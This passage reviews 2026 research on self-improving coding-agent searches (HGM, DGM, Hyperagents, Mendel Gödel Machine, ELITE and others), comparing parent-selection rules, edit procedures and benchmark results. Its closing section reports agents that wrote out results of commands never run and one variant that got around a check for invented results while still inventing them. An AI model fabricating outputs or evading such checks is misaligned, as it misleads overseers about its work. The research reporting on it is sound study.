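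An agent's average success rate can rise even as it stops solving some tasks. All 16 evolved agents in that study solved some tasks that the original agent had never solved in eight attempts, but failed every time on others that the original had solved. One banking agent raised the average success rate by 5.2 points while gaining 13 tasks and losing 10. Of the 11 agents whose average improved, eight also cost more per attempt.

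None of this directly tests the HGM, because AHE always edits the newest eligible variant and doesn't choose among parents as the HGM does. Choosing parents better might lead to improvements that AHE misses. The HGM's gain of 11 tasks outside Verified also suggests that its search found something reusable, though Wang and colleagues did not measure how many attempts the starting agent would have needed to match that result.

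Terminal-Bench may be a poor benchmark for finding better scaffolds. Wang, Zhu and colleagues point out that agents already do well on it with only a shell and a short prompt, so many of the remaining failures may be due to the model. The best scores have risen since, and Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports 85.0% for that model.

They therefore turned to long games, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules and gets frequent feedback. They used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, where the score measures how efficiently an agent completes the levels, relative to humans. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it refined its play under a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it revised the scaffold during play. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. When the agents could revise only their memory, they scored 59.3 and 25.9, so new tools and skills accounted for much of the gain. The tools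 they wrote included one for comparing successive frames and another for marking routes.

On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the improvement was smaller, from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. In both experiments the agents adapted their scaffolds to one game at a time. This makes the results good evidence that changing a scaffold can help more than making another attempt, but the HGM's problem is harder because it requires one scaffold that works across many tasks.

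## Other rules for choosing what to expand

The HGM estimates a variant's potential from its descendants, which are expensive to test. In its main experiments, each variant cost nearly $6, at roughly 40 cents per test and 14 tests per variant. Until a variant has children, the HGM can use only the variant's own score.

Several systems from 2026 use other evidence, such as the text of a code change, records of earlier edits, or the list of tasks that a variant no longer solves. This evidence can be available before a variant has any children, but it may not predict anything about them.

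### Forecasting the effect of an edit

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) adds a forecaster to Hyperagents, a successor to the DGM whose agents can also rewrite the procedure that produces edits. The forecaster, called an Improvement Dynamics Model, is a program that calls a language model. It receives the archive, the chosen parent's result on each task and the proposed code change. For each coding task, it estimates the probability of four outcomes: the child's patch passes the tests, the patch fails them, the run doesn't finish, or the run ends without a patch. The child's predicted score is the average probability of passing across these tasks.

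A fixed rule, similar to the DGM's, chooses the parent before the forecaster runs, so the forecast affects only the edit. The parent drafts an edit, the forecaster predicts the child's score, and the system corrects that prediction for the forecaster's average error so far. If the corrected prediction is below the parent's actual score, the parent receives the forecast and gets one chance to revise the draft. Suppose a parent solved four of ten tasks, the forecaster predicts 43% for the draft, and its past predictions were 6 points too high on average. The corrected prediction is 37%, below the parent's 40%, so the parent can revise. The system never rejects an edit, and it tests the child even if the second forecast is worse than the first.

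Every five generations, an agent also edits the forecaster, using the record of past predictions and outcomes. The new version replaces the old one only if it better predicts the results of the next five children. On Polyglot, the new version had the lower error in 19 of 28 comparisons, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

Xie and colleagues ran each method five times for 40 generations, with the same parent-selection rule. Their main measure is the best score found so far, averaged over all 40 generations, so finding good agents early raises it. On Polyglot, the median was 30.6% with forecasts and 21.0% for plain Hyperagents. On 166 tasks that the search had not used, the agents selected with forecasts gained 13.3 points over the initial agent's 16.3%, compared with 5.4 points for those from plain Hyperagents. However, the forecasting version used 3.4 times as many tokens,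 and with equal token budgets its lead on the main measure shrank from 46% to 11%.

The scoring rules probably enlarge these differences. A child must solve four of ten screening tasks before it can attempt the other 50; otherwise it scores zero on them. Only 5% of the children in a typical plain run passed the screen, compared with 45% with forecasts. The main measure therefore depends heavily on how soon a search produces its first child that passes.

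Revising a draft could help even without a forecast, so Xie and colleagues also ran a version that revised every draft once without one. Its median was about 26.2%, a little over half of the gain that the version with forecasts made over plain Hyperagents. The remaining 4.4 points have a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +9, and with equal token budgets the difference falls to 1.2 points. Five runs are too few to show that forecasts speed up the search, but forecasts do seem to improve the average child. When both versions revised every draft, children solved 36.5% of the screening tasks with forecasts and 29.3% without.

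Some of the forecaster's successes are mundane. In one run, an edit to a prompt left part of the text outside its quotation marks, which broke the program. For every task, the forecaster gave an 88% probability that the run would not finish. The parent then repaired the file, and the child solved 11 tasks. An ordinary syntax check would have caught the mistake with almost no computation.

### Letting agents rewrite the selection rule

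The DGM and the HGM choose parents by formulas that the agents cannot edit. In an appendix to *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues let the agents edit the selection rule. The search started by choosing parents at random, then used the newest agent's code to make each choice. They ran this version five times on two tasks, predicting whether conferences accepted papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot.

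With random selection throughout, the average test score on the two tasks rose from 0.030 to 0.428. It reached 0.491 with self-edited selection and 0.532 with the usual hand-written rule. None of the differences is statistically significant. The self-edited version was also handicapped because it began with random choices and always gave control to the newest agent, however weak.

In every run, the agents soon wrote versions of UCB, the family of bandit rules to which UCT belongs. A typical one ranked variants by

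normalized score + c × √(ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

where N is the number of children in the whole archive, n is the number of the variant's own children, and c sets the weight of exploration. With 20 children in the archive, the bonus is 1.74c for a variant with no children and 0.78c for one with four. A childless variant therefore gets a large bonus, but only because the search knows little about it. Two childless variants with equal scores get the same value. Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent variants, and explored more when scores stopped varying. The rules that Zhang and colleagues print count a variant's children but ignore how well those children scored, so the agents did not rediscover the HGM's estimate.

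*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent much more freedom. The agent directs a search for a program that solves one problem, such as a contest puzzle or speeding up a routine for a graphics chip. Between batches of attempts, it can rewrite any part of the search. The candidates are solutions to the problem, not versions of the agent, so a good parent is a program that agents can improve, whether or not it can edit code itself.

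The agent changed parent selection in 19 of 21 runs. In most of those, it abandoned the initial rule, which chose parents in proportion to their scores, because the scores differed too little. On the contest problem Stack of Boxes, for example, the starting program scored about 9,259 and the final one 9,489, so strictly proportional selection would make the final program only 2.5% more likely to be chosen than the starting one.

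Several later changes corrected the agent's own earlier rules:

- On Balancing by Balance, another contest problem, six attempts ran at once. The rule favoured the best parent that had no recorded children, so five of seven attempts went to the same parent before any of them had finished, and none improved on it. The agent then divided each parent's weight by 1 + 0.7 × (finished children + children in progress). A parent with two finished children and three in progress has less than a quarter of the weight of an equally good parent with none.
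- On LayerNorm, a graphics-chip task, the agent gave up to 1.75 times the weight to programs that differed structurally from the best one. It later found that this bonus was going to lines that had stopped improving while the leader's line had not. It replaced the bonus with a weight of 2.5 on the leader.
- On ConvDiv, also a graphics-chip task, the agent valued each program by its own speed or its best child's, whichever was higher. This ranked a parent with a speedup of only 1.13 above a program with a speedup of 2.85, and led to the two worst results of the batch. The agent cut the weight of this lineage score to 5%.

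The ConvDiv episode resembles a small test of the idea behind CMP, and the idea did badly. But the episode covered only one batch, and the rule had an obvious flaw. It credited the parent for a fast child that was already in the population, where the search could have chosen the child directly.

Self-written rules can also be wrong. In the Balancing by Balance run, a rule for choosing which programs to keep ranked them in reverse order and kept the five weakest. The agent corrected the rule and brought back a discarded program, which became an ancestor of the final winner.

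On ten contest problems with hidden test cases, Organon's average score was 20.5% above that of EvoX, the next best system, and it came first on all ten. It also won on three of four graphics-chip tasks, but EvoX and ShinkaEvolve beat it on two geometry problems. The systems used the same main model and at most 100 attempts per task, though not the same number of tokens. Ahmed and colleagues analysed one run per task, in which the agent also changed how it wrote, checked and stored programs. They state that they cannot tell from this record what any single revision contributed.

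### Searching without benchmark scores

*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) drops both the scores and the choice of parent. Two lines of agents run side by side for ten generations, and the newest agent in each line always makes the next edit. It can first read the records of the previous edit in both lines, including the reasoning, commands, failures and resulting code. One line has instructions to build tools for things it does badly, and the other to get better at changing course when something fails. The agents can run local checks on their code but receive no benchmark tasks or results.

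The shared records let ideas cross between the lines. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the editing model, one line added a tool in its first generation for replacing an exact piece of text, and the other line had one by the second generation. A failure-recovery procedure passed in the opposite direction.

Yang and colleagues tested the final agents on three benchmarks with two families of models. The two final agents scored higher on average than the initial agent in all six combinations. The largest gain for a single agent was on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 43.8% to 55.1%. A search cost $6.52 with the GPT models and $4.03 with DeepSeek's, while searches guided by scores cost between $7.53 and $12.35.

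The agents from the cheaper search were about as good. With DeepSeek's models, both solved 87.3% of 110 SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 86.4% for a search that chose its parents from an archive and 81.8% for one that always edited the latest version. But the last two searches had only ten development tasks to guide them. Even for an agent with a true success rate of 80%, a score on ten tasks has a standard error of about 13 points, so the comparison is a poor test of how much scores can help a search.

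The evidence that past experience helps is weaker. Without the records, the average score on 120 SWE-bench Verified tasks was 83.8% instead of 86.7% with DeepSeek's models, and 74.2% instead of 76.2% with GPT's. Yang and colleagues ran each search once, and the differences are between two and four tasks per agent.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, also search without benchmark scores, but rely mainly on reading code. Several of them worked on the HGM. Their method, ELITE, keeps a single line of agents. In each generation, the current agent proposes seven improvements and builds each one into a separate child. A language model then compares the children's code, decides which changes work together, and writes a new version of the parent that combines them. This version replaces the parent only if it passes automatic checks,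 for instance that it runs and can call its tools. The only record of past experience ELITE uses is a short history of earlier instructions and the reasons for them.

The success rates in the table are averages of three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as are ELITE's hours and cost. The hours and costs for the DGM and the HGM come from one run each. The DGM and the HGM used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, and none of the methods used the other two benchmarks for this purpose.

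| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 | $8 |

ELITE scored slightly below the DGM and HGM on the tasks that guided their searches, and well above them on the two benchmarks those searches did not use. On both of these, each of ELITE's three runs beat every DGM and HGM run. The DGM's agents gained 27 points on SWE-bench Pro and nothing on the other two benchmarks, which suggests that a search guided by one benchmark may mostly find changes that suit it. With Qwen-3.7-Plus, the HGM transferred better, gaining 8 points on Polyglot, but ELITE still scored higher on both unused benchmarks.

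These runs also provide a repeated comparison of the DGM and the HGM, which the HGM paper lacks. The HGM's lead of 1.7 points on SWE-bench Pro is one task, or about 1.2 standard errors. In one run each with Qwen, the DGM was ahead by one task. The HGM's clearest advantage is again that it takes less time.

Both SelfSearch and ELITE always build on the latest working version of a line. This was the worst of the variations tested with the DGM in 2025. Better models are a likely reason for the change, because when almost any working edit helps, it matters much less which one the search builds on. Ren and colleagues tested the seven children from ELITE's first successful generation after the search had ended. One was broken and solved 3.3% of the tasks, but the other six solved between 76.7% and 83.3%, up from their parent's 60.0%. In the DGM's logs, the average edit gained about one point.

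This may hold only while the scaffold has obvious faults. After the first successful generation reached 81.7%, four more added only five points in total, with two setbacks. The gains also depended on the automatic checks, without which the average over the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the initial agent's 62.7%.

### Breaking ties by regressions

The smallest change among these proposals keeps the benchmark score as the main criterion. *Beneath the Surface*, the study by Wang and colleagues with the shared editor, also presents Audit-Guided Evolution (AGE), a modification of A-Evolve, which always edits the variant with the highest validation score. If several variants share that score, AGE picks the one with the fewest regressions, meaning tasks on which it does worse than the initial agent. It breaks any remaining tie at random.

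Suppose the initial agent solved 8 of 20 validation tasks and two variants each solve 10. The first variant lost one task and gained three, while the second lost four and gained six. AGE edits the first because it lost fewer tasks. With one attempt per task, tied variants have the same difference between gains and losses, so the variant with the fewest losses also has the fewest gains. The rule therefore selects the variant whose results changed least. This protects abilities the agent already had, but a small change isn't obviously a sign of potential. The second variant solved six new tasks, and a later edit might recover the four it lost.

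AGE had the highest average success rate in all four settings, measured over eight attempts per task:

| | Initial agent | A-Evolve | Best of the four existing methods | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 27.4% | 26.3% | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| Banking, Codex | 30.3% | 28.1% | 36.9% | 38.1% |
| Command line, MiniSWE | 65.9% | 68.0% | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| Command line, Codex | 69.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 73.5% |

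In three settings, AGE also lost fewer of the tasks that the initial agent could solve than A-Evolve did, and in the fourth it lost the same number. Its leads over the best existing method are small, between 0.9 and 1.6 points, and come from one search per setting. Wang and colleagues also designed AGE by studying runs on the same two benchmarks.

The results are weak evidence about the tie-break, because AGE changed four parts of A-Evolve at once. It also diagnoses failures differently, gives the editor stricter instructions, and accepts a child that ties with its parent if the child is cheaper to run. This last change may be why ties for first place can occur. A-Evolve accepts a child only if it beats its parent, and the parent is always the top scorer. If only accepted variants can become parents, each newly accepted variant scores higher than all the others, so there is never a tie for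 first place.

### Judging a variant before it has children

| Approach | Basis for judging a childless variant |
|---|---|
| HGM | Its own test results |
| *Predict Before You Modify* | A forecast of its own test results, made from its code change |
| Self-edited rules in *Hyperagents* | Its own score, plus a bonus for having few children |
| Organon | Its own score, plus features such as its size or structure |
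| SelfSearch | None: the newest agent is always the next parent |
| ELITE | A reading of its code |
| AGE | Its own score, then the tasks it has lost |

A model that reads the code can try to distinguish two variants that nobody has tested yet, which rules based on test results or counts of children cannot do. To measure the code's contribution, Xie and colleagues repeated the forecasts for 15 edits from the paper-review and robotics runs while withholding the code change. The average error was 16% lower with the change than without it, so the code carries information about a child's results that its parent's results do not.

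Testing the children still seems to give a better choice than reading their code, at least on the benchmark that supplies the tests. In one variation of ELITE, the language model picked one of the seven children by reading their code, and the final agent solved 83.3% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks. When the search instead ran each child on 30 of those tasks and kept the best, which takes 210 tests per generation, the final agent solved 91.7%. On each of the two benchmarks that the search didn't use, the methods differed by two points. Ren and colleagues ran each variation only once.

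These forecasts and readings estimate only how well a child itself will work, whereas CMP measures what its descendants could become several edits later. Xie and colleagues suggest that a future forecaster might identify sequences of edits that help only after several steps, but theirs predicts one step ahead.

Organon's agent came closest to a rule for judging a variant's potential without needing its descendants. On Stack of Boxes, it noticed that redesigns had produced large gains only when the parent program was smaller than about 27 kilobytes. It began to reserve between 30% and 55% of its choices for compact programs, and the final program would have won the original contest. The agent tried a similar rule on VGG16, a graphics-chip task, but dropped it after thirteen redesigns of compact programs all fell short of the best in their batches.

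## Changing how new variants are written

The HGM changes which variant the search edits next but keeps the DGM's editing step. A language model still reads the log of one failed task and proposes an improvement, which the parent then implements. If this step mostly produces random changes, even a perfect choice of parent can bring only limited gains. Several systems from 2026 therefore base the edits on more evidence, or let the agents rewrite the procedure that produces them.

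### Whether edits repair the failure shown

When the DGM bases an edit on a failed task, it picks that task at random from the parent's failures. This allowed He to treat the DGM's public logs as a randomized experiment. If showing the editor the failed task's log has no influence on which tasks the edit repairs, the child should solve that task no more often than the parent's other failures. For example, if a parent failed 40 tasks and its child solves 5 of them, the task shown has a 5 in 40 chance of being among the five. Adding up these chances over many edits gives the number of shown tasks that should be repaired by chance.

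Across 145 edits from six runs, the children solved 12 of the tasks shown (8.3%), compared with an expected 16.4. They solved 11.6% of their parents' other failures, a difference of −3.3 points (95% confidence interval −8.2 to +2.0). The test would have detected an eight-point advantage about 89% of the time, so a large targeted effect is unlikely, though a small one remains possible. The edits also did not detectably help with other tasks in the same programming language or repository.

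The logs may still be useful, because the DGM's instructions call for general improvements, and an edit that helps equally with every failure would show no targeted effect. Early in the SWE-bench run, three different failures led to the same proposal, to let the editing tool change a range of lines. This was a sensible edit that almost any failure could have prompted. Still, an edit that removes the cause of one failure should fix that failure more often than a randomly chosen other one, unless all the failures have the same cause. Part of the problem may be that the agent that writes the code is given only the proposal, not the failed task.

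In a further experiment, the editor, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, revised its own written instructions after being shown one question it had got wrong and the correct answer. With the revised instructions, it solved that question 52% of the time and the other questions it had previously failed 27% of the time. But the average score fell by 19 points, because a typical revision fixed about 10 of 37 wrong answers and broke about 44 of 143 correct ones. More than half of the newly wrong answers ran out of space or ignored the required format, often because the revision had dropped the line about length and format.

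The revisions did better when many failures shared one removable cause. After He planted wrong rules in the instructions, they raised the score by 5.4 points on average. In a second study, each bug in a tool-using agent's helper code affected several families of tasks. Showing the editor a different failure from the same family worked about as well as showing it the target itself, while a failure from another family worked much worse. The models were small and the faults mostly artificial, so the results may not apply to stronger agents. But they suggest that edits help most when they fix a fault behind many failures, and that a single log is a poor way to find such a fault.

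### The Mendel Gödel Machine

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps the HGM's search policy but gives the editor logs to compare. Liu and colleagues define three kinds of edit, which they call operators:

| Operator | Evidence given to the editor | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Clonal mutation | One variant's log of one failed task | The variant has failed at least one task |
| Reaction-norm mutation | One variant's logs of several tasks | The variant has attempted at least two tasks and failed at least one |
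| Cross-lineage hybridization | Two variants' logs of the same task | Variants from different lineages have attempted the task, and at least one failed |

Clonal mutation is the HGM's usual edit. The second operator is named after the biological term for how one genotype develops in different environments. The search picks at random among the available operators, with weights of 0.10 for clonal mutation and 0.45 for each of the others, so when all three are available, only a tenth of the edits rely on a single log. The comparisons need no extra tests because they use logs from tests the search has already run.

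Hybridization uses two variants' attempts at the same task. If only one variant solved it, the search edits the one that failed. If both failed, it edits the one with the higher success rate. The edited variant reads the other's log and works out what to change in its own scaffold, without copying any of the other's code. In one run, a variant began treating tests as a specification before writing any code, matching their exact function names, expected values and error messages. A separate lineage acquired this practice through hybridization with a descendant of that variant, and the resulting child solved a JavaScript exercise that its parent had failed.

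The theoretical argument is that comparisons leave fewer suspected faults. Suppose that a scaffold has L parts, each either correct or faulty, and that a task succeeds only if k particular parts are all correct. One failure leaves k suspects. If only one of them is faulty, a random guess finds it with probability 1/k. If the same fault caused two failures, it must be among the parts that both tasks need. The expected number of these is

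1 + (k − 1)² / (L − 1)

With 100 parts and five per task, this is 1.16, so the chance of guessing correctly rises from 20% to at least 86%. Another variant's success also rules out suspects, because any relevant part the two scaffolds share must be correct.

The calculation for two failures assumes that they share a fault. In the same model, with randomly chosen tasks and between 10 and 80 faulty parts, two failures share one only about 11% to 18% of the time. When they don't, searching the parts they have in common won't find the cause of either. Failures may share a fault more often in real scaffolds, since a clumsy editing tool can spoil attempts at almost any task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the argument depends on a recurring fault and on an editor that can use the comparison.

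Their simulation assumes that edits based on comparisons are 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2 times as likely to repair a fault as clonal edits. The advantage over the HGM disappears at a ratio of 1, when comparison adds no diagnostic value, and grows as the ratio rises. The simulation therefore shows, as expected, that better edits produce better agents. Only real searches can show whether comparing logs leads to better diagnoses and so to better edits.

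### The comparison with the HGM

Liu and colleagues ran both systems from the same starting agent with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the backbone model. Each search had 200 tests and made 24 expansions. They then tested the agents evolved on Polyglot, without further changes, on two benchmarks that the searches had not used.

| | Starting agent | HGM | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
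| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Each row covers about 60 tasks. The lead on SWE-bench Verified is three tasks, which could easily be luck. The lead on Polyglot is nine tasks, assuming the set had 59, which is less likely to be luck. The Mendel agent also solved 210 of the 225 tasks in the full Polyglot benchmark, so its high score did not depend on the tasks used in the search.

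But each method ran only one search per benchmark, and the HGM may have had bad luck on Polyglot. It returned an agent that had taken just 14 tests, compared with 35 for the Mendel agent. With so little evidence, it could have overlooked a better variant in its own tree.

The ablations add to this doubt. Without reaction-norm mutation, the system scored 79.7% on Polyglot, and without hybridization it scored 74.6%. The HGM, which uses neither operator, scored 77.9%, so adding hybridization alone gained one task and adding reaction-norm mutation alone lost two. Only the two together produced the large gain. They may complement each other, since a habit found by one can spread through the other. The full system may also have had one unusually good run, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

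The transfer results make it more likely that the Mendel agent from Polyglot is better than the HGM's. It solved eight more of the SWE-bench Pro tasks and seven more of the Multilingual ones than the HGM's agent, whose own drop on SWE-bench Pro, from 16.7% to 13.3%, is only two tasks. The SWE-bench agents also ranked in the same order with new backbone models. The starting agent, the HGM's agent and the Mendel agent scored 50.0%, 60.0% and 66.7% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 45.0%, 70.0% and 75.0% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. However, these tests reuse agents from the same few searches, so they can show that one agent is better than another, but not that the same method would produce the better agent in a new search.

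The advantage may also depend on the backbone. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model specialized in coding, the HGM reached 40.0% on SWE-bench Verified and the Mendel Gödel Machine 41.7%, a difference of one task. Liu and colleagues suggest that this model is worse at the general reasoning needed to diagnose a failure. Their explanation is plausible, because more evidence helps only if the model can interpret it, but they ran each search only once.

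### Sharing experience across a population

The Mendel Gödel Machine compares two variants at most. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, had earlier proposed treating a group of agents, instead of a single one, as the unit that evolves. In their experiments, each group has two parents. The search ranks variants by

success rate × √novelty

where novelty is the average distance between a variant's pattern of solved tasks and the patterns of the four variants most similar to it. The top two become parents. Each contributes its past code changes and an attempt at a task it failed, with the log and test result. Both parents read the shared material, and each then edits its own code to produce one child.

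Weng and colleagues compared this method with a version of the DGM that produced the same number of agents on the same schedule of backbone models. Group evolution reached 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot, while the DGM reached 56.7% and 68.3%. The two SWE-bench scores seem to come from different task sets, though, because 56.7% matches 34 tasks out of 60 but no whole number out of 500, while 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. It is safer to compare each method's third-best agent, since both of those scores fit a set of 60 tasks. Group evolution's solved 38 and the DGM's solved 29, which is still a large lead. Some of that lead could come from the different rule for choosing parents.

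The agents' histories show how sharing might have helped. Of nine useful tools that appeared during the searches, group evolution's best agent had eight and the DGM's had five. The DGM also found the other four, but on branches that its best agent did not descend from. Weng and colleagues also report that group evolution's best agent drew on 17 earlier agents and the DGM's on 9. This is weaker evidence that sharing helped, because an agent with two sources of experience per generation will have more ancestors whether or not they were useful.

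Sharing also made repairs faster. After the researchers planted a bug in an agent's scaffold, group evolution fixed it in an average of 1.4 rounds over five trials, compared with 5.0 for the DGM. The faster repair is unsurprising, because the broken agent could read a working partner's records, but it is still useful in a search where many edits break something.

In *The View from Nowhere*, Yan, Hou and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from the chosen parents to the whole population. They noticed that, in one run of group evolution, the variants together solved nine more of the 60 search tasks than the best single variant. They interpret this gap as evidence that the best variant had failed to absorb useful abilities from the others.

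Some of the gap is due to chance, however. On Polyglot, the final agent from group evolution averaged 92.0% over five evaluations but solved every task at least once. The same agent ran each time, so the eight-point gap between its average score and the share of tasks it solved at least once does not reflect any difference in ability.

Population-centred evolution first chooses a parent and a task. A language model then reads the records of all variants that have attempted that task and writes a short summary. The summary contains counts of each outcome, an explanation of why some variants succeeded and others failed, and a list of files to inspect. In a separate step, the same model checks this explanation against the parent's code and log before proposing an edit.

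Seventeen variants had left records for one Django task. Six had solved it, ten had submitted no code change, and one had changed only tests. Earlier edits that allowed more retries had not reliably fixed the missing submissions. The summary drew attention to how a run ends, and the parent's code let a run finish without checking that a change existed. The child gained this check and a limited number of repair attempts. Ten missing submissions out of 17 are much stronger evidence of a fault in the scaffold than one would be.

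Yan and colleagues compared their method with group evolution, giving both the same models, starting agent, parent-selection rule and number of children. They ran each method twice on SWE-bench and three times on Polyglot.

| | Group evolution | Population-centred evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Best search score, SWE-bench (60 tasks) | 70.0% | 75.0% |
| Best search score, Polyglot (60 tasks) | 85.6% | 99.4% |
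| Final agent, SWE-bench (200 tasks) | 68.9% | 72.1% |
| Final agent, Polyglot (225 tasks) | 90.8% | 96.7% |

The search scores are averages over the runs, and every run of the population-centred method beat every run of group evolution on the same benchmark. This lead is therefore better supported than the Mendel Gödel Machine's lead over the HGM, which is based on one search per method on each benchmark. The final scores come from one agent per method and include tasks used during the search. On tasks the searches had not used, the lead works out to about 4 tasks out of 140 on SWE-bench and 11 out of 165 on Polyglot. The population-centred method also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot, even counting those spent on the summaries, because its agents' attempts were much shorter.

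In the Polyglot ablations, four versions that gave the editor some comparison across the population ended between 98.3% and 100%. Three versions without such a comparison ended between 90.0% and 93.3%, even though one of them supplied a separate summary of every variant's record. Counts of outcomes alone worked about as well as the full summary of the population. This fits the idea that an editor benefits from knowing how common a failure is, although most of these versions were run only once.

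The comparison did not need a large population, either. The four successful versions reached at least 95.0% by the second generation, when there were at most three earlier variants to compare. On Polyglot, most of the benefit may therefore have come from finding one common fault early.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

All these systems still use a fixed procedure for turning evidence into an edit. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, makes that procedure part of the code the agent can change. A hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including itself. The first meta agent gets little more than the instruction to "modify any part of the codebase", the results of earlier variants and the number of rounds left. In the main experiments, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

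This freedom brought no visible gain on coding. Over five runs, the hyperagents' median score rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The original DGM had reached 38.0% and 30.7%, respectively, though its instructions were written specifically for coding agents.

The other experiments used the paper-review and robot-reward tasks on which agents also rewrote the selection rule. Coding skill matters less in these tasks. The robot search favored reward functions that made a simulated four-legged robot walk forward, while the final test measured how high the functions made it raise its body, which is best done by jumping. Each search ran on both tasks for 100 rounds, and the table gives median test scores over five runs.

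| | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Original DGM | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents, but the first meta agent makes every edit | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the original DGM and both reduced versions. Their lead over the DGM with instructions rewritten by hand was not significant, so the system roughly matched what a researcher could achieve by adapting the instructions. The zeros for paper review also exaggerate the differences. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the early progress came from fixing this.

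Self-editing may help partly by keeping more children functional. In the DGM's SWE-bench runs, He found that 49% of attempts produced a working agent when agents edited themselves, compared with 33% when the original agent made every edit. On Polyglot, the figures were 75% and 23%. As the agents changed, the original agent broke them more often when editing them. A search with more working children has more chances to find a good one, even if the average edit is no better.

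Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether hyperagents had learned to improve agents. From each of the earlier paper-review and robot runs, they chose the hyperagent whose descendants had improved on it most, giving distant descendants less weight. This criterion is similar to lineage potential. They gave the chosen hyperagents a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems. They then froze the meta agent and let it edit task agents for 50 rounds, so any gain had to come from skills the meta agent already had.

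| Transferred from the earlier runs | Median gain in test score after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

The gain came almost entirely from the meta agent. Agents from the DGM with rewritten instructions showed no gain in a similar test. The successful meta agents had added tools such as a log of scores and a written memory of earlier attempts. In one memory entry, a meta agent recorded that an edit had overcorrected the paper reviewer, which now accepted 94% of papers, and planned stricter rejection criteria.

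This is good evidence that an improvement procedure can carry over to a new task, but it is unclear how general the learned skill is. The initial grader also scored zero because of its output format, so a meta agent that had learned to fix formats and check results could produce much of the gain without being better at the harder improvements that come later. With 200 rounds and an editable meta agent, searches that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.64 and searches from scratch reached 0.61, but the difference was not significant. The learned skills saved time at the start, but there is no clear evidence that they kept compounding.

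### Value outside the clade

Borrowing between lineages also lets a variant contribute to agents outside its own clade, which its CMP does not count. Suppose variant D solves 40% of the tasks and none of its descendants does better, so its CMP is 40%. Variant E solves 55% but fails some tasks that D solves. E reads D's log and produces a child that solves 65%. The child belongs to E's clade, so it raises E's CMP but not D's, even though the search would not have found it without D. Under global metaproductivity, the expansion that created D would get credit, because that measure depends on the final agent, wherever it is in the tree.

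The Mendel Gödel Machine has this problem because it combines borrowing with the HGM's clade counts. Its estimate gives D no credit for the new child and may overrate E, whose other descendants might have no such help. The testing policy worsens the problem by giving most tests to strong variants. In the HGM, a test only measures how good a variant is. Once variants learn from one another's logs, other variants can also learn how to solve a task from a test of D, so the test may be worth running even if D has no chance of becoming the final agent.

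Hybridization can also override the choice of parent. The search selects a parent because its clade looks promising, but if that parent solved the shared task and the other variant failed it, the search edits the other variant instead. The child then joins the other variant's clade, so the search has expanded one lineage based on evidence about another.

One remedy would be to count a variant that supplies a log as a second parent. This might work for occasional exchanges between two lineages, but in population-centred evolution one edit can draw on every variant that has attempted a task. Almost every early variant would soon count as an ancestor of every new one, and the early variants' clades would be too similar to rank.

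Withholding some logs at random and comparing the resulting children would be more informative, because it would measure what each log contributes. The experiment on failure feedback followed the same logic, and its results suggest that this would take many edits. Even with 145 edits, He's test would have missed a six-point advantage more than a quarter of the time, and a Mendel search makes only 24.

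## Search with evaluators that change

All these estimates of lineage potential rely on test results, so they are only as good as the tests. An early example comes from a separate 150-round search that Zhang and colleagues ran because the DGM's agents sometimes wrote out the results of commands they had never run. An automatic check looked for invented results on three SWE-bench tasks and gave each variant a score of up to 2. One variant scored 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had got around the check and still invented results.

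Such cases were more common when the agents could read the scoring code. Zhang and colleagues therefore hid it, and this variant appeared anyway. Sakana AI says that the archive's record of every change made the trick easy to detect, but that preventing such attempts needs more work.

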